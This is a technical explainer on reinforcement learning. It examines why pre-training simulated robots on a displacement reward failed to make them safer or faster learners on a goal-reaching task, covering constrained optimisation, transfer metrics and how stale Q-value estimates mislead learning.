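# Why pre-training on an auxiliary reward can fail to transfer safety and performance to a target reward in reinforcement learning

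## What pre-training on one reward carries over to another

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal, called the reward. Learning from scratch is slow, and on a physical machine the errors can cause damage, so engineers often split the training into two phases. They first train the agent on a stand-in reward, usually in a simulator or a laboratory, and then on the reward they care about. They hope that what the agent learns in the first phase, called pre-training, will make the second faster or less damaging.

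What an agent learns by pre-training on one reward sometimes does not carry over to another. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) reports that simulated robots pre-trained on one reward were no safer on a new task than robots trained from scratch, and in some cases were worse off. The paper briefly suggests two causes: adapting to a new reward signal is hard in general, and one of the agents began the new task with an estimate of future reward learned from the old one. Judging these explanations requires knowing what such an agent consists of and what "worse off" means.

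### A robot with two rewards

A small wheeled robot moves around a room with a few hazardous patches on the floor. In the first phase of training, its engineers reward each step according to the distance the robot moves. In the second phase, they reward it for reaching a marked goal, and they want it to stay off the hazards. Distance is the auxiliary reward, used only in pre-training, and reaching the goal is the target reward, which the engineers ultimately want the robot to maximise. If they copy the robot's neural networks into the second phase and keep training all the weights, they are fine-tuning it.

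The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (where the robot is and what its sensors report), a set of actions (motor commands), a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function that gives a number for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The robot's policy, written π, is its rule for choosing actions. Its return is the sum of all later rewards, each shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay:

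$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Yang and colleagues use γ = 0.99 in their experiments, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now.

The Q-function, $Q_\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following π from then on. It depends on the room, the policy and the reward. A long empty corridor leading away from the goal has a high Q-value when distance is rewarded and a low one when only reaching the goal is rewarded, even though the room is the same. The survey *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) lists many ways in which an old and a new task can differ, including the physics, the available actions and the starting point. Here, the reward changes but the dynamics stay the same, as in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues,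 2016).

Most of the agents in this literature are actor-critics, which use one network, the actor, to implement the policy and another, the critic, to approximate the Q-function. At each update, the algorithm takes a recorded step and moves the critic's estimate for that state and action towards $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next step. It then adjusts the actor to favour actions with high critic estimates. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used version, also gives the actor a bonus for keeping its choices random, which helps exploration. The entropy weight α sets the size of this bonus. The reward affects SAC's actor only through the critic, so errors in the critic lead to errors in the agent's behaviour.

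### Putting a limit on harm

Nothing so far keeps the robot off the hazards. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost *c* for each step and a threshold *d*, and the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

Yang and colleagues assigned a cost of 1 to every unsafe interaction and set the cost limit *d* to 5, 8 and 25 in three increasingly difficult environments, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. A policy counts as safe if its expected total cost stays within *d*, so a safe robot may still touch a hazard now and then.

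SAC-Lagrangian, the algorithm behind much of their work, handles the limit with two separate critics. The reward critic, $Q^r$, predicts future reward, and the cost critic, $Q^c$, predicts future cost. The actor maximises

$$Q^r(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) - \beta\, Q^c(s,a),$$

where β is the safety weight. The algorithm raises β when predicted cost exceeds *d* and lowers it when there is room to spare. Suppose that a shortcut across a hazard has a predicted reward of 12 and a predicted cost of 6, against 9 and 1 for a detour. Leaving the entropy bonus aside, with β at 0.5 the shortcut wins, 9 to 8.5. With β at 1 the detour wins, 8 to 6. So β works as an exchange rate between cost and reward, and the right rate depends on how large the rewards are.

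### "Auxiliary" before, and "auxiliary" during

The word "auxiliary" also has a second use in reinforcement learning, for extra objectives that run alongside the main reward in a single phase. The best-known example is an agent named UNREAL, from Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*. While it learned to collect apples and reach goals in three-dimensional mazes, it also learned to change the pixels in each part of its view and to predict the next reward. The overall objective was a weighted sum,

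$$\mathbb{E}[R] + \lambda \sum_c \mathbb{E}[R^{(c)}],$$

with $R$ the main return and each $R^{(c)}$ the return on one invented side task. The side tasks shared network layers with the main one and served only to improve those layers; the agent never acted on the side policies. It averaged 87% of expert human performance in the mazes, against 54% for the same base algorithm without the additions.

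A shaping bonus is similar. The engineers might give the robot a small extra reward for each step towards the goal while it is learning to reach the goal. In all these arrangements, the target reward drives the updates from the first step, and the designer can lower λ if the side task interferes. In pre-training, the auxiliary reward is gone by the time the target reward is introduced, so the designer can no longer reduce its influence by lowering λ. UNREAL's success is therefore poor evidence about pre-training, though both are called auxiliary learning. Yang and colleagues used both kinds of auxiliary reward. Their pre-training reward was the size of the robot's displacement at each time step, and their own method later added a bonus, alongside the target reward, for imitating a safe, already trained guide.

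### The parts an engineer can copy

"Copying the agent" can mean several things, because a trained SAC-Lagrangian agent consists of parts that engineers can keep or reset separately.

| Part | What it holds | Trace of the old reward in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy weights | A rule for choosing actions | Habits that paid when distance paid: long, fast runs |
| Reward critic $Q^r$ | Predicted future reward | Total: its outputs are forecasts of distance |
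| Cost critic $Q^c$ | Predicted future cost | Indirect: the hazards are the same, but the forecasts assume the old policy's routes |
| Safety weight β | Exchange rate between cost and reward | Its value suits the size of the distance rewards |
| Entropy weight α | Price of randomness in units of reward | The same, if the algorithm tunes α at all |
| Optimiser state | Running averages of recent gradients | Size and direction of the last updates on distance |
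| Stored data | Recorded steps: state, action, reward, cost, next state | Out-of-date reward entries, and only the places the old policy went |

Carrying over the reward critic need not be harmful, even though it is the part most closely tied to the old reward. *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions* (2022) starts each new agent with the previous agent's value network (a critic that scores states rather than actions), so that the first updates push the policy towards regions the old reward favoured. This suits the paper's method because each new reward is built to resemble the previous one and to be high in neighbouring regions. Rewards for distance and for goal-reaching may not resemble each other in that way.

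Discarding the critic can also hurt performance. In *PIRLNav* (2023), which trained robots to search for objects, fine-tuning an imitation-trained actor with a randomly initialised critic made performance drop rapidly, because the critic's poor estimates distorted the actor's updates. *PIRLNav* avoided this by first training the critic on trajectories from the frozen policy, then training both together. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains no critic during pre-training, then briefly trains a new one on stored data before the actor relies on it.

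The optimiser state seems a less likely cause. Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps running averages of the gradients and of their squares, along with a step counter. Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach (2023), in *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL*, argued that averages from one loss contaminate learning on the next, and they raised scores on Atari games by resetting them. *Adam on Local Time* (2024) disputes that explanation because resetting only the step counter improved performance on a range of tasks, a gain that contamination can't explain. Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2022) ran a more direct test in *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*. They copied parts of a SAC agent one at a time between 100 pairs of simulated robot-arm tasks, and copying Adam's averages made a negligible difference. Their tasks differ in the objects the arm handles as well as in the reward, so the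 result applies only loosely to the distance-and-goal robot.

Stored data is the only thing carried over from which engineers can largely remove the old reward's influence. Each stored step records where the robot was, what it did and where it ended up, and all of that stays true when the reward changes. *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) replaces the reward in each record with the one another task would have given. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026), which trains robots in two reward phases, stores the reward terms separately so that the algorithm can recompute the total after the switch. Both need an off-policy algorithm, such as SAC, that can learn from actions its current policy did not choose. However, when Wołczyk and colleagues kept every earlier task's data in the buffer and trained on old and new data together, learning on the new tasks became much worse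 than from scratch. Relabelling also cannot supply data about places the robot never visited.

Some agents also learn a predictive model of their environment. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) froze or reset different combinations of these agents' actor, critic, transition model and model of when episodes end. The transition model is a natural part to keep when the reward changes, because it predicts the next state, which doesn't depend on the reward.

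### Better or worse than what?

The baseline for measuring transfer is an agent that learns the target task from scratch, with the same algorithm and randomly initialised networks. Transfer is positive if the pre-trained agent learns the target task better or faster than this baseline, and absent if it does no better. Transfer is negative if the pre-trained agent does worse or learns more slowly than the baseline, even if it keeps improving during training.

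Wołczyk and colleagues put a number on the comparison. Let AUC be the average success rate over the whole training run, and $\mathrm{AUC}^b$ the same for the baseline. Forward transfer is then

$$\mathrm{FT} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC} - \mathrm{AUC}^b}{1 - \mathrm{AUC}^b}.$$

If the baseline averages 0.40 and the pre-trained agent 0.55, forward transfer is 0.15/0.60, or 0.25. The researchers classed a pair of tasks as positive or negative only when the 90% confidence interval lay entirely above or below zero. Copying the entire actor, including the output layer, helped in 37 of the 100 pairs, hurt in one and made no clear difference in 62. Some of those 62 could hide a small effect, because each experiment used ten random seeds, as in the work of Yang and colleagues.

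Whether pre-training appears to help also depends on whether its time is counted. Taylor and Stone distinguish counting total time, including the source task, from counting only time on the target task. Yang and colleagues count only target-task time, reasoning that one pre-trained guide can serve many target tasks. This makes it easier for pre-training to show a benefit, so a failure to show one is stronger evidence against transfer.

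For safety a single average is too coarse, and Yang and colleagues adapted the older transfer measures into four:

- **Safety jump-start:** how much closer to the threshold *d* the pre-trained agent's expected cost is, in the first episodes, than that of the agent from scratch. If the pre-trained agent already starts below *d*, the measure is the gap between *d* and the cost of the agent from scratch.
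- **Change in time to safety:** the difference in the number of interactions each agent needs before its expected cost falls within *d*.
- **Return jump-start:** the difference in return at the start.
- **Change in time to optimum:** the difference in the number of interactions each needs to reach the best performance.

They compare two methods on the two return measures only when both methods stay within the cost limit. Otherwise, a robot that moves straight through hazards could appear to learn faster.

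The measures can conflict, as the invented figures below show, with *d* set at 10 and no discounting. The cost columns show two robots learning on their own. The return columns show a second trial, in which a human operator brakes for both robots so that neither exceeds the limit.

| Interactions | Cost per episode, from scratch | Cost per episode, pre-trained | Return, from scratch | Return, pre-trained |
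|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 25 | 14 | 5 | 8 |
| 200,000 | 9 | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| 300,000 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 13 |
| 400,000 | 8 | 9 | 20 | 16 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 8 | 20 | 20 |

The pre-trained robot starts out ahead, with a safety jump-start of 25 and a return jump-start of 6, but it learns more slowly. It needs 400,000 interactions to become safe, while the robot without pre-training needs 200,000, and it reaches the best return 200,000 interactions later.

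Neither pair of measures is enough to decide which robot an engineer should want. With 1,000-step episodes and linear interpolation between the rows, the total cost over the whole trial is about 7,400 for the robot trained from scratch and about 5,950 for the pre-trained one, so the pre-trained robot does less damage during the trial, though it is slower. Which robot has the higher total return depends on when the trial stops. Taylor and Stone describe a transfer ratio, which is the gain in total reward from transfer divided by the total reward of the agent without transfer. For these robots, it is about +45% at 200,000 interactions and about −10% at 500,000.

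## The safe-navigation experiments in which pre-training did not help

The failed transfer was a side result for Yang and colleagues, who were testing a method in which a safe, already trained guide helps a new agent learn. Two of the baselines were agents pre-trained on a displacement reward and then trained further on the target reward. The paper covers their results in three sentences, a few lines of an appendix and some learning curves. The comparison is still a useful test because only the reward changed between the two phases, while the robot, the hazards and the cost signal stayed the same.

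### Three rooms of increasing difficulty

The experiments ran in Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei released in 2019. A robot starts at a random position on a flat map and has to reach a goal. It should avoid hazards (marked patches of floor) and vases (objects it can knock into). The policy chooses a direction from simulated lidar readings, which give the positions of other objects relative to the robot. The robot does not observe its own coordinates.

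| Task | Robot | Obstacles | What changes between episodes | Units in each of two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Point | One hazard | The robot's start | 32 |
| Semi-dynamic | Car | Four hazards, four vases | The robot's start and the goal | 64 |
| Dynamic | Point | Eight hazards, one vase | The robot's start, the goal and every obstacle | 256 |

The target reward was Safety Gym's own reward, which rewards progress towards the goal at each step and adds a fixed bonus for reaching it. A robot cannot get closer to the goal in one step by more than the distance it moves, so driving straight at the goal scores well on both this reward and the displacement reward. Driving in circles earns just as much displacement reward but makes no net progress towards the goal.

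Yang and colleagues chose displacement to make their guide explore. They acknowledge that it does not explicitly reward visiting new places, but found that longer steps and more random actions together moved the robot further. In the static and semi-dynamic rooms, a guide trained on displacement covered a larger area than one trained only to act as randomly as the cost limit allowed.

An episode's total cost is the number of unsafe interactions in it. The cost limit allows unsafe interactions in 0.5% of a full episode's steps in the static room and 2.5% in the dynamic room. Yang and colleagues recorded cost and return during training, and tested the learned policy for 100 episodes after each epoch, a fixed block of training. They plotted the mean and standard deviation over ten random seeds.

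### SAC-Lagrangian and CPO

The two pre-trained algorithms depend on old reward estimates to different degrees. SAC-Lagrangian learns off-policy, storing up to a million past steps and drawing on them repeatedly. Its reward critic, $Q^r$, also learns partly from its own estimate for the next step, so an error in that estimate carries over to the estimate for the current step until enough new rewards have corrected both.

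Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, works on-policy. It collects a batch of steps with the current policy $\pi_k$, uses the batch for one policy update and then discards it. The update looks for the best policy in a small neighbourhood of the current one:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[A^r(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A^c(s,a)\big] \le d, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta.$$

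The expectations run over states that $\pi_k$ visits and actions that the candidate policy π would take there. The advantage $A^r(s,a)$ is how much more reward an action brings than the current policy's average in that state, and $A^c(s,a)$ is the same for cost. $C(\pi_k)$ is the current policy's expected total cost. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and δ caps the difference. CPO estimates the cost of each candidate policy and rules out those over the limit, so it doesn't need a slowly adjusted safety weight like SAC-Lagrangian's β. If no nearby policy satisfies the limit, CPO takes a step that only reduces cost.

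CPO has no $Q^r$. Common implementations train a network to predict the reward that follows from each state, but they use it mainly as a baseline for the returns they have just collected, and they refit it on every new batch. An out-of-date reward estimate should therefore do less damage in CPO than in SAC-Lagrangian, and for a shorter time.

Yang and colleagues pre-trained each algorithm in a copy of the target task, with displacement in place of the target reward. These agents had a goal sensor during pre-training because their networks needed the same inputs in both phases. The guide in Yang and colleagues' own method had no such sensor, so they count this as an advantage for the pre-trained agents. The advantage is probably small, because displacement does not depend on where the goal is, so pre-training could not teach the networks how to use the sensor's readings.

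### No safer than learning from scratch

Yang and colleagues present the results as curves and describe them in words. They give no table of values, and for the pre-trained agents they do not calculate the safety jump-start or the change in time to safety, although they define both measures in the same paper. Their descriptions amount to the following:

| Task | Both algorithms from scratch | SAC-Lagrangian after pre-training | CPO after pre-training |
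|---|---|---|---|
| Static (*d* = 5) | Unsafe at first, able to become safe | No obvious improvement | Large improvement |
| Semi-dynamic (*d* = 8) | Unsafe at first, able to become safe | No obvious improvement | No obvious improvement |
| Dynamic (*d* = 25) | Never safe | No obvious improvement | No obvious improvement |

The entries for the pre-trained agents describe the policies in the 100-episode tests. Yang and colleagues write that starting from a safe policy did not improve either algorithm's safety during training and "may have negative effects". They do not name the tasks in which they saw harm or say how large it was. The results are reasonable evidence that transfer was absent in five of the six combinations of task and algorithm, but the evidence of negative transfer is much weaker.

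The training plots give a rough idea of the scale of the costs. Their axes for cost per episode go up to about 300 in the static room and 80 in the other two, both in the paper and in Yang's dissertation, *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023). A cost of 300 would mean unsafe contact in almost a third of the steps of a full episode. But the axes cover seven methods and the spread between seeds, so these limits don't show how high the cost was for the pre-trained agents in particular.

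Pre-training could have improved safety considerably, because agents trained from scratch exceeded the cost limit early on even in the easier rooms, and neither algorithm ever became safe in the dynamic room. Yang and colleagues' guided method stayed within the limit there, even though it trains the new agent with SAC-Lagrangian, and its guide had been trained on displacement. So this kind of pre-training can produce a policy that avoids hazards, and the difficulty was keeping that ability during further training on a new reward.

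The lack of any visible benefit is odd because the hazards and physics were the same in both phases. A copied policy should therefore start with the same expected cost it had at the end of pre-training, as Yang and colleagues prove for their guide. If that cost was within the limit, the pre-trained robots should have been safer than untrained ones for at least the first few episodes. The plots may be too coarse to show this early benefit. In the static room, 50 epochs cover 1.25 to 1.5 million interactions, or 25,000 to 30,000 per epoch, which is at least 25 full episodes. If each plotted point averages a whole epoch, an agent could start safe and become unsafe before the first point. An early benefit that disappears would have different causes from the absence of any benefit, and the published curves may not show which occurred.

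### What the pre-trained agents carried over

Yang and colleagues described the experiment in the published paper, the dissertation and an earlier workshop paper, *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022). The only copied part they name in any of the three is "an initialized $Q^r$", though their phrase "a safe initialization" implies that they copied the policy weights too. They do not specify what happened to the cost critic, the safety weight β, the entropy weight α, the optimiser's running averages or the stored data. They also do not say whether pre-trained CPO kept its value networks or how long pre-training lasted.

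These details could change the diagnosis. For example, SAC-Lagrangian lowers β whenever predicted cost is below *d*, and a newly initialised cost critic usually outputs values close to zero, which is below all three limits. If the experimenters copied the policy but started $Q^c$ afresh, the algorithm would begin by lowering the penalty for touching hazards, whatever the robot was doing. The agent could then lose its safe behaviour even if $Q^r$ were not misleading.

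Data stored during pre-training could cause a similar problem. If the old steps stayed in the buffer with their displacement rewards, $Q^r$ would have kept learning the old reward during the second phase. An observer might then wrongly attribute the slow adaptation to the critic's starting weights.

### The explanation and its weak points

Yang and colleagues account for the result in two sentences. They infer that an agent has trouble generalising once its reward signal changes, and cite a 2021 paper by Igl and colleagues. They then add that the difficulty is especially clear for pre-trained SAC-Lagrangian, which started with an initialised $Q^r$. The argument has three parts:

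1. Pre-training on displacement brought no safety benefit on the target task.
2. Adapting to a new reward signal is hard in general.
3. Starting with a $Q^r$ learned from the old reward makes it harder still.

Only the statement about safety benefits is an observation. The other two are proposed causes, and both appear in almost identical words in the 2022 workshop paper. Yang and colleagues added another method for comparison before the 2023 publication, but they did not add an experiment to test the explanation.

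CPO in the static room was an exception, as its tested policy improved greatly after pre-training. Yang and colleagues note this but do not explain it, beyond calling the room relatively simple. The reward changed there just as it did in the other two rooms, so a new reward does not always prevent pre-training from helping. CPO may have benefited because the goal never moves in the static room, so the agent can succeed by learning to reach a single place, while in the other rooms it has to learn to follow its goal sensor. If so, the difficulty of adapting depends on how much new behaviour the agent must learn for the target reward.

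The experiments also did not measure the general difficulty of adapting. Yang and colleagues rely on a citation of Igl and colleagues for that, and they cite the same paper for three separate claims. In their introduction, they claim that reusing a policy can be harmful because the agent meets new trajectories as the policy changes. When they describe their method, they claim that an agent trained for one task generalises poorly to another, and in the results they claim that a new reward signal causes the difficulty. Igl and colleagues found that the shifting data of ordinary reinforcement learning can leave a network worse at generalising, which fits the claim about trajectories best.

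Varying the auxiliary reward would test directly whether the change of reward caused the poor transfer. If it did, agents should transfer worse the less their pre-training reward resembles the target. Another test would be to pre-train an agent with no task reward, only the cost limit and the bonus for random actions. This agent would have no displacement habit to unlearn, so if it also failed to benefit from pre-training, something else would have to be the cause, such as the length of the training. Yang and colleagues did train such a policy, but they used it only to guide another agent, not as a starting point for fine-tuning.

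The claim about $Q^r$ has some indirect support. Pre-training helped CPO in the static room but did not help SAC-Lagrangian, as one would expect if an old reward critic holds an agent back. However, the algorithms differ in several other ways. CPO limits how far the policy can move in one update, which might protect a useful starting policy, and it does not reuse old data. Either difference could also explain why pre-training helped only CPO.

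Something besides a stale $Q^r$ probably contributed to pre-training's failure to help, at least in the harder semi-dynamic and dynamic rooms. Pre-training did not clearly help CPO there either, and CPO has no $Q^r$ to carry over. Pre-trained CPO may have started with an out-of-date value network, which would be a milder form of the same problem. But CPO refits this network on fresh returns throughout training, so the old values seem unlikely to have blocked learning over more than two million interactions.

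A later experiment in Yang's dissertation supports the same conclusion. A student agent with newly initialised networks learned to reach a goal in one task and to push the correct button in another, with help from a guide trained in advance. When the guide was very safe but explored little, the student stayed safe during training but ended up with a lower reward than an agent learning from scratch. The guide influenced the student only by taking over after an unsafe step and by rewarding imitation, so it hurt performance even though no reward critic had been copied into the student.

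Yang and colleagues compared an agent that started with the old policy, the old critic $Q^r$ and possibly several other old parts against one that started with none of them, and they never reset $Q^r$ alone. Two more runs of SAC-Lagrangian would help separate the causes, one with the old policy and a new $Q^r$, and one with a new policy and the old $Q^r$. If the old critic is the main problem, replacing it should let the agent benefit from its pre-training, and copying only the critic into a new agent should slow that agent's learning. If the policy network is slow to adapt, replacing the critic should make little difference. The new critic would first need some training on the target reward with the policy frozen, because *PIRLNav* showed with object-search robots that a randomly initialised critic can quickly ruin a good pre-trained policy.

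## How an initialised Q-function misleads learning on a new reward

The experiments of Yang and colleagues can't show how much harm the old reward critic did, but the definition of a Q-function gives part of the answer, because it determines exactly what an old critic gets wrong after the reward changes. Many of these errors are harmless, while others can stop an agent from ever finding the right action.

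### The error is itself a Q-function

Suppose first that the policy π stays fixed and only the reward changes, from $r^{\text{aux}}$ to $r^{\text{tgt}}$. The robot takes the same routes with the same probabilities under either reward, so one can subtract the two Q-functions term by term:

$$Q^{\text{aux}}_\pi(s,a) - Q^{\text{tgt}}_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(r^{\text{aux}}_t - r^{\text{tgt}}_t\big)\Big].$$

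The right-hand side is the expected discounted sum of the difference between the two rewards. The old critic's error is therefore the Q-function of that difference, and it is large wherever π leads to many steps on which the two rewards differ in the same direction. Barreto and colleagues use the same linearity of the Q-function in the reward for successor features, their method of separating the reward from the dynamics.

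In the navigation tasks, the difference between the two rewards is roughly the distance moved minus the progress made towards the goal, assuming both rewards use the same units and ignoring the bonus for reaching the goal. The difference is zero when the robot drives straight at the goal and twice the step length when it drives directly away. If the robot circles forever with steps of length *m*, the old critic predicts a return of 100*m* at γ = 0.99, although the robot's progress towards the goal roughly cancels out.

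A new critic that outputs zero everywhere is also wrong, with an error equal to the full target return. For a robot that always moves at an angle θ to the direction of the goal, progress is cos θ times the distance moved, so the old critic is closer to the truth than the new one only if θ is below 60 degrees. Starting from the old critic therefore helps in evaluating policies that already head roughly towards the goal, but hinders evaluation of the rest.

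Let δ be the largest gap between the two rewards at any state and action. Each term of the sum is at most $\gamma^t\delta$ in size, and $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, so the error is at most δ/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, a gap of 0.1 per step can add up to an error of 10.

Barreto and colleagues also bound the target return that an agent loses if it keeps running the policy that was best for the old reward. Let $\pi_{\text{aux}}$ and $\pi_{\text{tgt}}$ be the optimal policies for the two rewards. The loss splits into two parts:

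$$Q^{\text{tgt}}_{\pi_{\text{tgt}}} - Q^{\text{tgt}}_{\pi_{\text{aux}}} = \big(Q^{\text{tgt}}_{\pi_{\text{tgt}}} - Q^{\text{aux}}_{\pi_{\text{aux}}}\big) + \big(Q^{\text{aux}}_{\pi_{\text{aux}}} - Q^{\text{tgt}}_{\pi_{\text{aux}}}\big).$$

The last bracket compares one policy under two rewards, so it is at most δ/(1−γ). The first bracket compares the best achievable return under each reward, and Δ denotes its largest size. An optimal Q-value equals the immediate reward plus γ times the best Q-value in the next state. Changing the reward alters the immediate part by at most δ and the rest by at most γΔ, so Δ ≤ δ + γΔ, and hence Δ ≤ δ/(1−γ). Adding the two bounds gives a loss of at most 2δ/(1−γ).

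With rewards between 0 and 1, δ can be as large as 1, and at γ = 0.99 the bound is then 200. No policy can earn more than 100, so a bound of 200 is uninformative. The bound can also be large when the difference between the rewards is harmless, such as when the target reward is the auxiliary reward minus a constant. The same policy is then best for both, as long as episodes don't end early.

Subtracting the best constant first tightens the bound by reducing δ to half the spread between the largest and smallest differences. For distance and progress, the differences run from 0 to 2*m*, so δ becomes *m* and the bound becomes 200*m*. Returns on the progress reward run from −100*m* to 100*m*, so even the tightened bound allows the worst possible loss. This kind of theory can guarantee transfer between nearly identical rewards, but it gives no useful guarantee for rewards as different as these.

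The old critic is out of date because its estimates assume the old policy as well as the old reward. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) makes the point about policy for agents whose reward never changes. The pre-trained critic estimates the value of the starting policy, while fine-tuning needs the value of a better one. Every actor-critic has to correct this error continually as its policy improves, and a change of reward adds another error to correct.

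### Large errors can be harmless

If the auxiliary reward is 0.99 higher than the target reward at every step and otherwise identical, and γ = 0.99, the old critic's estimates start 99 too high everywhere. A sweep updates every state and action once, replacing each estimate with the target reward plus γ times the estimate for the next step. After one sweep, the estimates are still 0.99 × 99 = 98.01 too high. After *n* sweeps the error is 99 × 0.99ⁿ, which takes 687 sweeps to fall below 0.1. Yet the error is always the same for every action, so the best action in each state keeps the highest estimate, and an agent that always takes the highest-rated action behaves optimally from the first step.

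Much smaller errors can do more damage if they change the order of the actions. Consider a single choice between a bad action that pays 0 and a good one that pays 1. A greedy agent takes whichever action has the higher estimate and then moves that estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward it received (a learning rate of 0.1). Its behaviour depends heavily on where the estimates start:

| Starting estimate, bad action (true value 0) | Starting estimate, good action (true value 1) | Times the agent takes the bad action |
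|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 on average, with ties broken at random |
| 10 | 2 | 22, the first 16 in a row |
| 5 | 6 | 16 |
| −5 | −4 | 0 |
| 0 | −5 | Every time |

The stale estimates start at 10 for the bad action and 2 for the good one. The bad action's estimate falls to 9, then 8.1, and takes 16 tries to drop below 2. The agent then tries the good action, but the good action's estimate is also too high and falls towards 1, so the bad action sometimes has the higher estimate again. The agent takes the bad action for the last time on its 45th choice.

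If the good action's estimate starts at −5 and the bad one's at 0, an agent that never explores will always choose the bad action. Each try gives a reward of 0, which matches the estimate, so the estimate doesn't change. Random exploration would correct this slowly. The good action needs 18 tries for its estimate to rise above 0, and an agent that picks at random on 10% of its choices would need about 360 choices to make those tries.

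Both estimates are too high by 5 in the row that starts at 5 and 6, and too low by 5 in the row that starts at −5 and −4. Such a uniform error would be harmless in full sweeps, but a real agent updates only the actions it takes. When all the estimates are too high, the estimate for the action it takes falls first and drops below that of the untested action, so the ranking becomes wrong during learning.

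### Starting too high or too low

An initial estimate is optimistic if it is above the true optimal value and pessimistic if it is below. An agent that acts on an optimistic estimate discovers the error, but a pessimistic estimate can keep it from trying the action that would reveal the error. Wiewiora (2003) notes in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that when an agent has to find a goal, pessimistic estimates can make the time needed grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With optimistic estimates, the time grows only polynomially, provided that each action always has the same result in a given state.

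A well-trained displacement critic is mostly optimistic about the navigation task. The best policy for displacement moves at least as far as the best policy for reaching the goal, and progress never exceeds distance. The old critic's estimates are therefore at least as high as the true target values, except where the goal bonus is large enough to make up the difference. This suggests the old critic would slow the robots down without trapping them, as in the table's second row. Optimism is still risky on a floor with hazards, because the robot corrects its estimates by trying actions.

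Some transfer methods deliberately start with optimistic Q-values. MaxQInit, which Mehimeh (2025) describes in *Value Function Initialization for Knowledge Transfer and Jump-start in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sets each initial Q-value to the highest value seen in earlier tasks. This keeps the guarantee of polynomial learning time, but a single unusual task can inflate the estimates and make learning worse. These results apply to Q-functions stored as tables, with a separate entry for each state and action.

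When a critic is a neural network, updating its estimate for one state also changes its estimates for nearby states, so they can stop being optimistic even for states the robot has never visited. Mehimeh adds that networks trained on slightly different tasks can give very different Q-values even when the best policies are similar, and that these values can be too high or too low. The argument that a displacement critic is optimistic therefore holds for an ideal critic but only roughly for a trained one.

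Adding a constant *b* to every reward has the same effect as changing the initial estimates. It moves every optimal Q-value by *b*/(1−γ) and leaves the best action unchanged. *Exploit Reward Shifting in Value-Based Deep-RL* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) uses this to control exploration. A new network usually outputs values near zero. If *b* is −0.5 and γ is 0.99, the true values fall by 50, so the network starts out 50 more optimistic than it would without the shift. A positive *b* makes it more pessimistic.

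Sun and colleagues tested the idea on a car that has to climb a hill and on four small grid mazes, with ten runs of each method. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward improved exploration. A popular curiosity bonus, which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, made the same algorithm perform worse than it did with no bonus. The bonus is positive and starts out high everywhere, so it makes the initial estimates pessimistic, and the agent has to visit a new state before it can collect the bonus there. The bonus helped when they shifted it so that it was always negative.

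In pre-training, the critic is fixed and the reward changes, but the same arithmetic applies. The critic starts out optimistic if the auxiliary reward was larger than the target reward, and pessimistic if it was smaller. Two auxiliary rewards that teach the same behaviour could therefore transfer very differently. Engineers could make a pessimistic critic optimistic by subtracting a constant from the target reward, although Sun and colleagues concede that they have no theory for choosing the constant.

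### Initial values as a form of shaping

Old Q-values also act like a shaping bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that one kind of bonus never changes which policy is best. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from *s* to *s'*. The agent can't gain by going in circles, because the falls in potential cancel the rises. The navigation tasks' reward for progress nearly has this form, with the negative of the distance to the goal as the potential, but the displacement reward, which the agent can earn by driving in circles, does not.

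Wiewiora proved that a Q-learning agent with this bonus learns exactly as it would without the bonus if its initial Q-values were higher by Φ(s). Let $Q_0$ be the first agent's initial table and $\Delta Q$ the sum of the changes so far. Both agents start with no changes, so suppose that their changes have been equal up to now. The second agent's next update is proportional to

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'}\big[Q_0(s',a') + \Phi(s') + \Delta Q(s',a')\big] - Q_0(s,a) - \Phi(s) - \Delta Q(s,a).$$

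Φ(s') is the same for every action, so it can move outside the maximum. The expression then contains $r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, which is the first agent's reward plus its bonus, and the remaining terms also match the first agent's update. By induction, the two agents make the same changes at every update. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on the differences between Q-values in a state, as they do under most exploration rules.

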